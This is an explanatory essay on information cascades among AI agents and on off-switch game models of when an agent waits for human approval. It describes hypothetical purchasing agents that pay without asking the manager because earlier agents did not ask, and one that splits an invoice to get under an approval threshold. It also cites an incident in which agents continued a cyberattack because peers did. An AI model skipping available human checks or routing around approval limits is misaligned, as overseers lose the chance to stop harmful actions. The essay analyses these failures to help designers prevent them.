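# Information cascades among AI agents that read each other's choices as evidence of human wishes

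## How one agent's refusal to ask can look like evidence to the next

An information cascade occurs when people decide one after another, each able to see what the earlier ones chose, and all make the same choice whatever their own information suggests. Economists have studied cascades since the early 1990s, mostly among humans. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, now work in large numbers and can often see what other agents did. An agent might use those choices to infer what humans want, including whether they want it to ask before acting. A cascade on that question could leave a whole group of agents acting without human approval, even if most of them had some reason to think a human expected to be asked.

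Suppose a company has handed its purchasing to AI agents. Ordinary orders go through automatically, but occasionally an agent has to handle an unusual payment, such as one to a supplier that wants half the money in advance or has just changed its bank details. The agent can pay, or it can ask the purchasing manager first. The company never wrote down which she prefers, so the agents have only hints. One agent has an old email in which the manager complained about needless questions. Another has a contract with a note in the margin to check any advance with her. Neither hint is conclusive, but hints like these are right more often than not. The agents can't see each other's hints, but they can all read the payments log, which records the date, sum and agent for each unusual payment, and whether that agent asked the manager before paying.

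Suppose the first agent's scrap of evidence suggests not asking, so it pays. The second agent's scrap suggests the same, and it pays too. The third agent has the contract note, which alone would have led it to ask. But it sees two payments made without a question and guesses that each of those agents had read something that made a question look unwelcome. That makes two scraps against one, all about equally reliable, so the third agent pays as well. A sensible new employee with the same note and log might do the same.

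The fourth agent sees three payments and no questions. The third payment adds no evidence, because the third agent would have paid regardless of its own note. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. Twenty-five of the first forty agents may hold notes in favour of asking, which would be enough to settle the matter if anyone read them together. The log will still show forty payments and no questions, because of what the first two agents happened to read. If those two had read notes like the third agent's, the log would have filled with questions instead. And because no agent asks the manager, she has no occasion to say that she would have preferred to be asked.

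### What deferring means, and why designers want it

In this and all later sections, an agent defers when it waits for a human's approval or correction before acting, and accepts it. It refuses to defer when it acts without a human check that was available, whatever its motive. "Refusal" may sound too defiant. An agent that pays because it believes the manager would rather be left alone has refused to defer, and so has one that pays knowing she would object.

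Deferring is one part of what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown. Asking before a payment is a small, everyday behavior related to it. Nate Soares and colleagues listed a broader set of corrigible behaviors in 2015, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

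Deferring is also different from obeying. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the people with a proper claim to direct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. If a supplier prints "no approval needed" on its own invoice, an agent that goes along with this is not deferring to a legitimate principal. Neither is an agent that follows the choices in the log, because the other purchasing agents have no authority to approve a payment. At most, their choices are evidence of what the person with the authority wants.

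Designers want agents to defer to humans because an agent can be wrong about what is good for the people it serves, and may know this. If it waits, the human can stop a harmful action and let a good one through. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turned this idea into a formal model, which a later section explains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the strength of the case for waiting depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and how confident it is that the human will decide correctly if asked.

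*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should think and behave, also gives practical reasons for caution before a model acts on its own judgement. The model often has limited context, so it may not know whether something odd has a legitimate explanation or whether someone is already dealing with it. It cannot always verify what it reads or talk the matter over with a trusted colleague, and someone may be deceiving it on purpose. Because the same model runs in many places at once, one mistake can be repeated many times. The document discusses a more dramatic case, in which a model finds evidence of massive fraud in the middle of a task, but the same reasons apply to a supplier with new bank details. The change may be routine or may come from a thief, and the manager can ring the supplier to find out.

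However, asking takes up the manager's time and keeps the supplier waiting, and for some payments she would prefer that the agent go ahead without asking. The agent therefore has to judge whether she wants a question about this payment, and the other agents' behaviour in the log could help it decide. If a firm rule required it to ask about every unusual payment, it would have no reason to consult the log on this point.

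### Private evidence, the public record, herds and cascades

Private evidence is what one agent knows about people's wishes that other agents cannot see. In the example it is the scrap of guidance, but in a real deployment it would include the agent's own instructions and the rest of its context. The public record is the set of earlier agents' choices that a later agent can see, which in the example is the payments log. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of research, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call these private signals and social information. They call it social learning when someone updates a belief after observing others.

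The log is misleading because it records agents' choices but not their reasons. The entry "did not ask" looks the same whether the agent had read clear permission, never thought of asking, or tried to reach the manager and found her on holiday. A later agent has to guess which. If the log also contained each agent's scrap of evidence, the fortieth agent could count the scraps, and the two early ones would soon lose their influence.

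A herd is a run of agents who all choose alike, whether or not their private evidence still matters. An information cascade is a narrower case in which each agent rationally makes the same choice whatever its private evidence, so later agents learn nothing new from that choice. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone reading the log. Suppose ten agents never opened the log, and each paid without asking because of its own scrap of evidence, but would have asked if that scrap had pointed the other way. They are a herd but not a cascade. An eleventh agent who finds their payments has ten separate pieces of evidence that the manager does not want questions, and she probably doesn't. If the ten agents had read the log, as in the story above, the entries would be identical but would reflect only two pieces of evidence.

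Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the choices alone. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this problem in human subjects by eliciting their beliefs as well as observing their choices. With AI agents, an experimenter can use a blunter test and run the same agent again with the same log but different private evidence. If the agent now asks, its private evidence still affected its choice. If it pays either way, it may be in a cascade, although an agent that ignores its private evidence for some other reason would also pay.

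Cascades also occur among people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), one of the papers that founded the subject, uses its own submission to journals as an example. A referee who cannot judge the paper's quality perfectly leans towards rejecting it after learning that another journal already has. A third referee, who knows of two rejections, leans further. Only rejections can accumulate in that example, because a single acceptance ends the process. A cascade in the payments log can go either way, towards every agent asking or towards none asking. The next section covers the mathematics of how often it goes the wrong way.

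### Four reasons to follow agents that did not ask

So far the purchasing agents have followed the log only because they want to know what the manager wants and treat other agents' choices as clues. This is **inference about human wishes**, the only one of the four reasons that produces a cascade about human wishes. It is also, at least in theory, the easiest to undo, because agents in a cascade rely on very little evidence and would readily change course if they learned something better. A short message from the manager to all of them, asking them to check advances with her, may be enough. The remedy is therefore better evidence, or some way for each agent's own small piece of evidence to keep influencing decisions.

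An agent may also skip the question because it **fears losing out if others act first**. Suppose two purchasing agents for different departments share a quarterly budget. One has an unusual payment to make and knows that the manager would like to hear about it, but the other agent may spend the remaining money while it waits for her answer. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) analyses situations in which agents that would each wait for a human if they were alone stop waiting when they have to account for each other. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two nations whose AI systems watch for cyberattacks. If each system expects the other to act without consulting anyone, both stand to lose by waiting for approval. A message from the manager about her wishes would not help the purchasing agent, because it already knows them. Changing the stakes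 would help. For instance, the company could set the money aside while the request is pending.

The agents in that model choose at the same time and with fixed beliefs, so none learns from another's choice. Agrawal and colleagues leave open what happens when agents update their beliefs by observing one another, as the purchasing agents do.

**Conformity** is harder to pin down. In experiments the word covers any movement towards a majority's answer, including movement that comes from sound inference. As a separate motive, it means following the group because it is the group, even when the others' choices carry no information and nothing is at stake in going along with them. One could test for it by telling a purchasing agent that the earlier agents had decided by coin toss. An agent that was only drawing inferences should then ignore the log, but a conforming one might still follow it. Bikhchandani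 and colleagues, in the 1992 paper, list a taste for conforming among the older explanations of uniform behaviour, along with penalties for deviants and benefits from doing as others do. They argue that uniformity of these kinds is rigid and hardens the longer it lasts, while a cascade gives way to small shocks. If that carries over to AI agents, the manager's message could fail to sway a conforming agent that reads and understands it. Training the agent not to follow a majority for its own sake, or hiding how many agents made each choice, would address the cause more directly.

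Finally, an agent may **copy a method that worked**. Suppose the payment system automatically sends anything above 10,000 euros to the manager, and the log shows that one agent split an invoice for 15,000 into two halves, which both went through. A later agent that already wanted to avoid the delay now knows how. It has learned a fact about the payment system, but it may have no view on what the manager wants, or it may be quite sure that she would be furious. More evidence about her wishes would not change what it does, so the company would do better to close the gap in the system.

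Agents can also act alike without following one another. If all the purchasing agents run on the same underlying model, and that model tends to misread the email about needless questions, they will all skip the question whether or not they can see a log. Showing that one agent influenced another therefore requires a comparison with agents that could not see what the others did. The shared misreading also makes the log weaker evidence for an agent that does read it, because ten agents making the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

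In practice the reasons are mixed, and an agent's own account of its motives may not separate them. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case in which OpenAI's agents carried on with a cyberattack. One of them gave "peers doing it" as a justification. It could have said this because it took its peers' behaviour as a sign of what was allowed, or because it simply went along with them. Agents in the same incident also copied methods that others had shared. The later sections sort the evidence from the laboratory and from this incident by the four reasons, because a designer needs to know why agents follow one another before deciding whether to give them better information, change the stakes, retrain them or fix the system they work in.

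## The economic theory of cascades

The economic theory of cascades began with two papers in 1992. The paper on fads and fashions by Bikhchandani and colleagues, which is the source of the story about journal referees, and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached much the same conclusion. Both papers are about people who, like the purchasing agents, decide in turn and can see what earlier ones chose, but not why. The people in these models reason sensibly and gain nothing from conformity itself.

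### A worked example

In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new surgical procedure. Adopting costs 1/2 and yields a value of either 1 or 0. The value is the same for every agent, and at the start 1 and 0 are equally likely. An agent should therefore adopt if it puts the chance that the value is 1 above 50%.

Each agent has one piece of private evidence, either favourable or unfavourable. The evidence is correct with probability p, which is above one half and the same for every agent. Agents' errors are independent of one another. Each agent sees all the earlier choices in order and knows that the others reason as it does.

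Suppose p is 0.7, and that an agent follows its own evidence when the overall case is exactly balanced. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply here using odds. The odds that adopting is right start at 1 to 1. A favourable piece of evidence multiplies them by 7/3, because it turns up 70% of the time when adopting is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. An unfavourable piece multiplies them by 3/7.

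The first agent has only its own evidence, so it adopts if that evidence is favourable and rejects if not. Anyone who sees its choice can therefore infer its evidence. Suppose the first agent adopted. If the second agent's evidence is also favourable, the odds favour adopting by 49 to 9, and it adopts. If its evidence is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and it follows its own and rejects. In both cases, the second agent's choice also reveals its evidence.

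The third agent can therefore treat the first two choices as two pieces of evidence and add its own:

| Earlier choices | Third agent's evidence | Odds that adopting is right | Chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adoptions | Favourable | 343 to 27 | 93% | Adopt |
| Two adoptions | Unfavourable | 7 to 3 | 70% | Adopt |
| One of each | Favourable | 7 to 3 | 70% | Adopt |
| One of each | Unfavourable | 3 to 7 | 30% | Reject |
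| Two rejections | Favourable | 3 to 7 | 30% | Reject |
| Two rejections | Unfavourable | 27 to 343 | 7% | Reject |

After two adoptions, the third agent adopts regardless of its own evidence, just as the third purchasing agent paid despite its note. Its evidence affects only its confidence, which the other agents can't see, so every later agent starts from the same odds of 49 to 9 and also adopts. After one adoption and one rejection, the two choices cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

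Under these rules, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the first two agents both have correct evidence and start a correct cascade. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both have misleading evidence and start a wrong one. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, no cascade starts, and the next two agents repeat the process. The chance that no cascade has started falls to about 18% after four agents and 1.3% after ten. The odds that a cascade is correct are 49 to 9, whichever pair starts it, so 9 in 58 cascades, about 15.5%, are wrong.

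A rational observer should be 84.5% confident that a cascade is correct, whether it is three agents long or three million. Seeing the others' choices does help, since an agent deciding alone would be right 70% of the time. But a simple majority count of twenty-five agents' evidence would be right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy would approach 100% as more agents were counted. Agents in a cascade don't reach this accuracy because their choices stop revealing evidence after the first few.

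Better evidence makes wrong cascades rarer. By the same arithmetic, about 31% of cascades are wrong if each agent's evidence is right 60% of the time, and about 6% if it is right 80% of the time.

### How much depends on the second agent

The original paper, by Bikhchandani and colleagues, uses a different rule for ties, in which an indifferent agent tosses a coin. If the second agent's evidence contradicts the first agent's choice, the second agent copies that choice half the time. When the first two choices match, later agents therefore cannot tell whether the second agent's evidence supported its choice or the coin decided it. The chance of ending in the correct cascade is then p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is about 75% when p is 0.7.

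A tie may not arise at all. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's evidence is very slightly better than the rest, perhaps because it is a senior surgeon. The second agent then has a reason to follow it even against its own evidence, and the cascade starts one step earlier. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such an agent a fashion leader. The consequences are large for so small a difference:

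| When the second agent's evidence contradicts the first agent's choice | Correct cascade after two agents | Wrong cascade after two agents | No cascade yet | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes by its own evidence | 49% | 9% | 42% | 15.5% |
| It tosses a coin | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 24.7% |
| It follows a slightly better-informed first agent | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

In the last row, the whole group does about as well as one agent on its own. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their later survey that a small bias can help. If the second agent slightly overrates its own evidence, it will not toss the coin, and everyone from the third agent on will decide better on average. They also mention an old way to limit the influence of fashion leaders. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that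 junior judges gave their opinions before hearing their elders'.

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a cascade is almost certain to start eventually with any finite number of kinds of evidence, not just two. Suppose every agent in a long line had followed its own evidence. Each choice would reveal something about that evidence, and together the choices would make the next agent nearly certain of the right answer. Its own evidence would then be too weak to change its choice, so it would ignore that evidence and a cascade would start. Cascades usually start long before the earlier choices are that informative, which is why they can be wrong.

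The paper's main medical example is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed more or less routinely on millions of children for decades, in most cases unnecessarily. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national average rate and others had three times the average, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. This pattern looks like a set of local cascades that started from different early choices, but doctors who trained together or disliked standing out could also have produced it.

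### Banerjee's version

Banerjee introduces the problem with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them in turn. Before anyone has private evidence, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of the hundred then receive evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person's evidence for B cancels the first person's evidence for A, leaving only A's initial advantage, so the second person goes to A too. The second person would have chosen A with either kind of evidence, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone after them, so all hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

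In the formal model in Banerjee's paper, the options are all the points on a line instead of just two, and exactly one of them pays. Each person has some chance, α, of receiving a tip naming an option. The tip is right with probability β, and otherwise names an option at random. People without a tip follow an earlier person, or pick option zero if there is nobody to follow. Two wrong tips will practically never name the same option, so if a person's tip matches an earlier choice, the tip must be right.

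Suppose the first two people chose the same option, other than zero, and the third has a tip naming a different one. The first person must have had a tip, but the second may have had none and copied. If so, the first person's tip and the third person's tip are equally likely to be right. If the second person did have a tip, it agreed with the first person's, and the shared option is certainly correct. The third person cannot tell which happened, but should follow the first two because following is better in the second case and no worse in the first. In Banerjee's formula, the advantage of following is proportional to α³β²(1 − β), the chance that the first two received the same correct tip and the third a wrong one.

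A large group can therefore miss the right option. Banerjee shows that the chance that nobody finds it stays above a fixed level however large the group is, and that this level can be arbitrarily close to 100% if tips are unreliable enough. If everyone with a tip acted on it without looking at the others, someone in a large enough group would almost certainly find the right option. Banerjee calls the result herd behaviour, which is essentially what other economists call a cascade.

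### The evidence that each agent withholds

Economists call a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the decider an externality. An agent in a cascade makes the best choice for itself given everything it knows, but the choice no longer depends on its private evidence, so later agents never benefit from that evidence. The agent has no reason to consider this loss because it falls on them. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, and Bikhchandani and colleagues call it the information externality in their survey.

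In the worked example, the third agent is right 78.4% of the time if it follows the rule in the first table, but only 70% of the time if it always goes by its own evidence. But its choice would then add a third piece of evidence to the record, and agents far down the line would be right 87.5% of the time instead of 84.5%. One agent would give up about eight percentage points of accuracy so that each of perhaps thousands of others could gain three. That would benefit the group, but the third agent, left to itself, has no reason to do it.

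This is why giving early agents less information can be better for the group. Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first twenty-five agents in the worked example chose in isolation, each would be right only 70% of the time, but the twenty-sixth would have twenty-five independent pieces of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) similarly suggest hiding the first choices until a certain number of people have chosen.

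### More choices, and stronger evidence

The cascade in the worked example depends on agents having only two choices. An agent that is 70% sure and one that is 93% sure both adopt, so observers can't tell them apart. If agents could choose any number between zero and one, and did best by choosing the number that matched their confidence, every choice would reveal exactly what the agent believed. Evidence would keep accumulating, and no cascade would form.

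A few extra options may not be enough, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the truth is either zero or one, each agent's evidence is right 70% of the time, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. With only zero and one to choose from, the first agent follows its evidence and expects a penalty of 0.3. If one half is also available, the agent chooses it whatever its evidence, because the penalty is then certain to be 0.25. The first agent does slightly better, but its choice reveals nothing about its evidence, so every later agent is in the same position and also chooses one half. Five evenly spaced options give a much better outcome than three. But if the evidence is right only 51% of the time, going from three options to forty-nine brings no improvement.

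A cascade can also end if some agents have very strong evidence. In the worked example, no agent's evidence can multiply the odds by more than 7/3, so no agent can overturn a record that has moved the odds further than that. Economists call such evidence bounded. Bounded evidence can take more than two values. Suppose it is a test score s between zero and one, with probability density ½ + s if adopting is right and 3/2 − s if it is wrong. Even a perfect score is then only three times as likely if adopting is right as if it is wrong. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s instead, a score of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, and a score close enough to one can outweigh any record. This evidence is unbounded, even though very strong evidence may be extremely rare.

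Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that when all agents want the same thing and see every earlier choice, they are sure to learn the truth in the long run if their evidence is unbounded, but may not if it is bounded. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains why. With bounded evidence, the record of choices eventually becomes too strong, or almost too strong, for any single agent's evidence to outweigh. With unbounded evidence, there is always some chance that the next agent will go against the record, so every choice still reveals a little, and an endless series of such choices would reveal the truth.

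The same work shows that a herd can last forever without being a cascade. Agents with unbounded evidence are never in a cascade, because any of them would go against the herd if its own evidence were strong enough. Yet from some point on, they all make the same, correct choice. As the record grows more convincing, evidence strong enough to override it becomes rarer, and this happens fast enough that the exceptions stop. If an agent does go against a long run of identical choices, later agents can infer that it had unusually strong evidence, so its choice may outweigh many conforming ones.

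Smith and Sørensen also found an intermediate case, which they call a limit cascade. It can arise when evidence is bounded but comes in infinitely many strengths. The record keeps moving closer to the point at which private evidence would stop mattering, but never reaches it. Every agent could in principle still choose differently, but from some point on nobody does, so to an outsider this looks just like a cascade. The choice they have settled on may be wrong.

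Unbounded evidence is probably not very reassuring. For some kinds of evidence, learning is so slow that the expected time before a correct herd forms is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no amount of data could show whether very strong evidence is extremely rare or nonexistent. They also show that the result fails if gathering evidence costs anything. Suppose agents in the two-choice model have to pay a small fee for their evidence. The first agent may find it worth paying. The second saves the fee by copying the first, since one more piece of equally good evidence could at most produce a tie. Everyone else does the same, so the whole group relies on one agent's evidence, which is wrong 30% of the time in the worked example.

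### When agents want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that every agent wants the same thing. If a vegetarian recommends a restaurant, another vegetarian learns more from it than a meat-eater does, and someone who doesn't know the recommender's diet may learn very little. In the extreme case, the record of choices contains no information even though every agent uses its private evidence. Suppose half the agents want to match the truth, the other half want to do the opposite, and nobody can tell which is which. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, the first group adopts 70% of the time when the high value is the true one and the second group adopts 30% of the time, so half of them adopt overall. When the low value is the true one, the two rates swap and half still adopt, so the record looks the same whichever value is true.

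Economists call this confounded learning. Unlike in a cascade, each agent still acts on its own evidence, but later agents can't infer that evidence from its choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues report Smith and Sørensen's general result that agents do not reliably learn the truth when there are finitely many preference types and evidence is bounded. They may end up in a cascade, a limit cascade or confounded learning.

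More varied preferences can help, however. In the model of Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), preferences vary continuously and over a wide range, so some agents are always close to indifferent and choose according to their private evidence. Choices therefore stay informative, and the group can learn the truth. But the agents need to know how common each preference is. In a related model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), agents meet in pairs and see each other's last choice. Even a tiny mistake about the mix of preferences can leave them all almost certain of the same thing, whatever the truth is.

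### When agents see only some of the others

In most real groups, no agent sees every earlier choice. Acemoglu et al. (2011) modeled agents who each see only some of their predecessors' choices, perhaps a random selection, and don't know exactly whose choices the others saw. They found that a group can learn the truth even with bounded evidence, provided that a few agents see no one else's choice.

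Bikhchandani and colleagues call such agents sacrificial lambs. In their example, the hundredth agent has a one in a hundred chance of seeing no earlier choices, the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance, and so on. All the others see the whole record. The isolated agents have to go by their own evidence, so they are wrong as often as a single agent would be, but their choices keep adding independent evidence to the record. They also become so rare that their mistakes hardly affect the group's average. On average, there would be only about seven of them among the first thousand agents and fourteen among the first million. That is enough for certainty eventually, but only after a very large number of agents have chosen. A group of a thousand would need many more isolated agents to benefit noticeably.

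Learning cannot occur under the opposite condition, in which new agents keep arriving who can see only some fixed set of early agents, however large the group grows. These newcomers have only their own evidence and that of the early agents, so nothing corrects the early evidence if it was misleading. Other models in the survey, in which agents choose repeatedly, give similar results about a "royal family", the term used in one of them for a small group that everybody watches but that does not watch everybody else.

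Showing each agent a small random sample of earlier choices is not enough either. Suppose each agent sees one earlier choice, picked at random. Once that choice is more reliable than a single piece of private evidence, the agent does best to copy it. The copy is only as reliable as the original, so the next agent copies too, and the record stops improving.

Wrong cascades can still form, and last forever, when agents see a little more than choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version in which each agent also learns the private evidence of the agent immediately before it. The record of earlier choices eventually outweighs two pieces of evidence, just as it outweighs one. Seeing results helps agents judge only the options that somebody has tried. In one example, everyone can see the payoff from each action taken. One action yields either 1 or −1, and another yields either 2 or −2.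 If the first agents try the smaller one and it yields 1, the rest may stick with it and never find out that the other would have yielded 2.

### Why a little public news can break a cascade

In the worked example, the odds in favour of the common choice stay at 49 to 9 however long the cascade lasts. If everyone then reads a public report that contradicts the common choice and is as reliable as one agent's private evidence, the odds fall to 7 to 3. An agent whose private evidence also contradicts the common choice now faces even odds and follows its own evidence. This ends the cascade, because the agent's choice is informative again.

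The original version is even more fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if agents settle ties by tossing a coin, public news weaker than a single agent's evidence can break the cascade, because the second agent may have joined by chance. If each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time, a public report that is right 57% of the time is enough to break the cascade.

Breaking a wrong cascade doesn't guarantee that a correct one will replace it. If the agents in the worked example were in a wrong cascade and the report is right, they have about a 59% chance of ending up in the correct cascade. In the other cases, more misleading private evidence returns them to the wrong one. Repeated news makes the correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public news, 81% of groups are in the correct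 cascade by the thousandth agent. The figure rises to 86% with an average of one public report per thousand agents, and to 98% with ten.

Once a cascade has started, public news can only help, because the agents' choices were no longer revealing any information that the news could suppress. Before the first choice, however, a public report very slightly more reliable than private evidence can do harm. It would start a cascade with the first agent, and in the worked example nearly 30% of groups would end up wrong instead of 15.5%. A much more reliable report would help at any time.

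Agents may even abandon a cascade without any news, if they suspect that the world has changed. In another example from the 1992 paper, each agent's private evidence is right 90% of the time, and after a hundred agents there is a small chance that the value of adopting is redrawn at random. The right choice changes in 5% of cases, but the group's behaviour changes in more than 9%, because agents who suspect a change consult their own evidence again, which is sometimes wrong.

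### Naive inference

All of this assumes that agents discount copied choices correctly. In the worked example, the third and fourth agents both know that the fourth can learn nothing from the third's adoption. People may not reason this way, but laboratory experiments can test whether they do. Under naive inference, an agent counts every earlier choice as independent evidence, even though later agents copied earlier ones. If it sees forty adoptions in a row, it counts forty favourable pieces of evidence when there may be only two.

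In the two-choice model this may not change what the agent does, since a rational agent would adopt as well, but it changes how the agent responds to news. A rational agent would consult its own evidence after one contrary public report, while the naive agent would need thirty-nine. Naive inference removes the fragility that makes an ordinary cascade fairly easy to correct, as the agent grows more certain with every copied choice it sees.

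The damage is worse in settings where rational agents would learn the truth. Eyster and Rabin (2010), whose work the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes, model one such setting, in which agents can choose from a continuous range, so each choice reveals exactly what the agent believes. In their model, however, each agent thinks that every predecessor acted on private evidence alone.

Agents that treat earlier announcements as independent evidence count the earliest evidence too many times. In a simplified example, each agent has one piece of evidence, worth one point for or against, and announces the sum of its own point and all earlier announcements. The second agent's total is correct. The third agent's total counts the first agent's point twice, because the second announcement already included it. The fourth agent counts that point four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times,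 giving it as much weight as the other nine agents' points combined.

Suppose the first two agents have misleading evidence and the next eight all have correct evidence. Counting each agent's evidence once gives eight points to two, and if evidence is right 70% of the time, the odds are about 161 to 1 in favour of the truth. The tenth agent's total is instead 256 points in the wrong direction, which means odds against the truth of a ninety-five-digit number to 1. Each agent honestly added its own evidence to all the earlier totals, but the later totals already included the earlier ones, so the first agents' evidence was counted many times.

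Discounting repeated evidence correctly can mean giving an earlier agent's opinion a negative weight, which may seem strange. Suppose the second and third agents each saw only the first, and a fourth agent sees all three. The second and third agents' totals both include the first agent's evidence, so the fourth agent should add those two totals and subtract the first agent's total, so that it counts this evidence only once. To do this, the fourth agent has to know who saw whom.

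Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In a 2016 model by Bohren, which Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss, some agents never look at the record, and the rest have to guess how many of these independent agents there are. If they guess roughly right, they eventually learn the truth, because the independent agents keep adding evidence that overturns any wrong cascade. If they greatly overestimate the number, they mistake a run of copies for separate evidence and grow ever more certain of the copied choice, whether it is right or wrong. If they greatly underestimate it, they dismiss even a long run as copying, so a few contrary choices are enough to change their minds, and they never settle on anything.

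## Formal models of an agent that can wait for human approval

In the cascade models, nobody can hand the decision to someone who already knows the answer. The purchasing agent can hand its decision to the manager, who knows what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) provides the usual model of that option, with one agent and one human.

### The off-switch game

The agent moves first and has three choices. It can act without approval, by disabling its off switch or, like the purchasing agent, by just paying. It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which for the purchasing agent means dropping the payment.

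The action is worth some amount U to the human, and U may be negative. If nothing happens, the payoff is zero. The agent receives the same payoff as the human, so it has no interests of its own, but only the human knows U.

| Agent's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the purchasing agent sees a 70% chance that a payment will gain the company 1,000 euros and a 30% chance that it will lose 1,500. Paying is worth 250 euros on average (700 minus 450), and dropping the payment is worth nothing. If the agent waits and the manager always decides correctly, the payment goes through only if it would gain money, so waiting is worth 700 euros on average.

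Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is still better when the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, although the agent gains less from it. This is because the human overrules the agent only when doing so helps her, and the agent's only goal is to help her.

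"The Off-Switch Game" was a response to an older worry that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that is certain of its goal can learn nothing from the human's decision about whether to switch it off, so it has no reason to wait for her if she might get it wrong. An uncertain agent can treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that its action was bad.

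That only works if her decision depends on U. If the manager approved 70% of payments at random, waiting would be worth 70% as much as paying, so the agent would do at least as well by immediately paying or dropping the payment, whichever it expected to be better.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

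To represent less extreme cases, the model has a parameter, beta (β), that sets how often the agent expects the human to choose wrongly. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). If β is zero, she never errs, and as β grows, her decisions approach a coin toss.

β is in the same units as U. If it is 1,000 euros, the manager approves about 95% of payments that would gain 3,000 euros, 73% of those that would gain 1,000, and 52% of those that would gain 100. She stops loss-making payments at the same rates. Most of her mistakes are therefore about payments that hardly matter.

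Waiting now has a drawback, since she may stop a good payment. Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly when it is still worthwhile, for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance v. The agent waits exactly when

|m| ≤ v / (2β)

The absolute value |m| measures how strongly the agent leans towards acting or towards dropping the action. The variance v, the square of the standard deviation, measures how unsure the agent is.

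Suppose the agent expects a payment to gain 400 euros, with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, and β is also 1,000. The threshold is 1,000,000 divided by 2,000, or 500 euros, so the agent waits. If it expected a gain of 600 euros it would pay without asking, and if it expected a loss of 600 it would drop the payment without asking. The threshold moves as follows:

| Agent's standard deviation | β | The agent waits if the gain it expects is between |
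|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros | −500 and 500 euros |
| 1,000 euros | 2,000 euros | −250 and 250 euros |
| 500 euros | 1,000 euros | −125 and 125 euros |
| 2,000 euros | 1,000 euros | −2,000 and 2,000 euros |

Halving the agent's uncertainty narrows the range more than doubling β does, because the variance is a square.

Comparing a possible gain of x euros with a loss of the same size makes the formula easier to understand. If the agent waits, it avoids the loss when the manager stops a bad payment but misses the gain when she stops a good one. Under the formula for her mistakes, she is e^(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad payment as the good one. Under the agent's bell curve, however, the gain is e^(2mx/v) times as likely as the loss. When m is v / (2β), these two factors are equal for every x, so the agent is indifferent between waiting and paying. If m is positive but smaller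 than that, the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she blocks, so the agent waits.

β describes what the agent believes about the manager, who may in fact be much more careful. An agent that wrongly thinks her careless will stop waiting for her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a more general version of this problem from Ryan Carey, who showed that an agent with mistaken starting beliefs about a human's rationality or values can resist correction even though its designers built it on this model.

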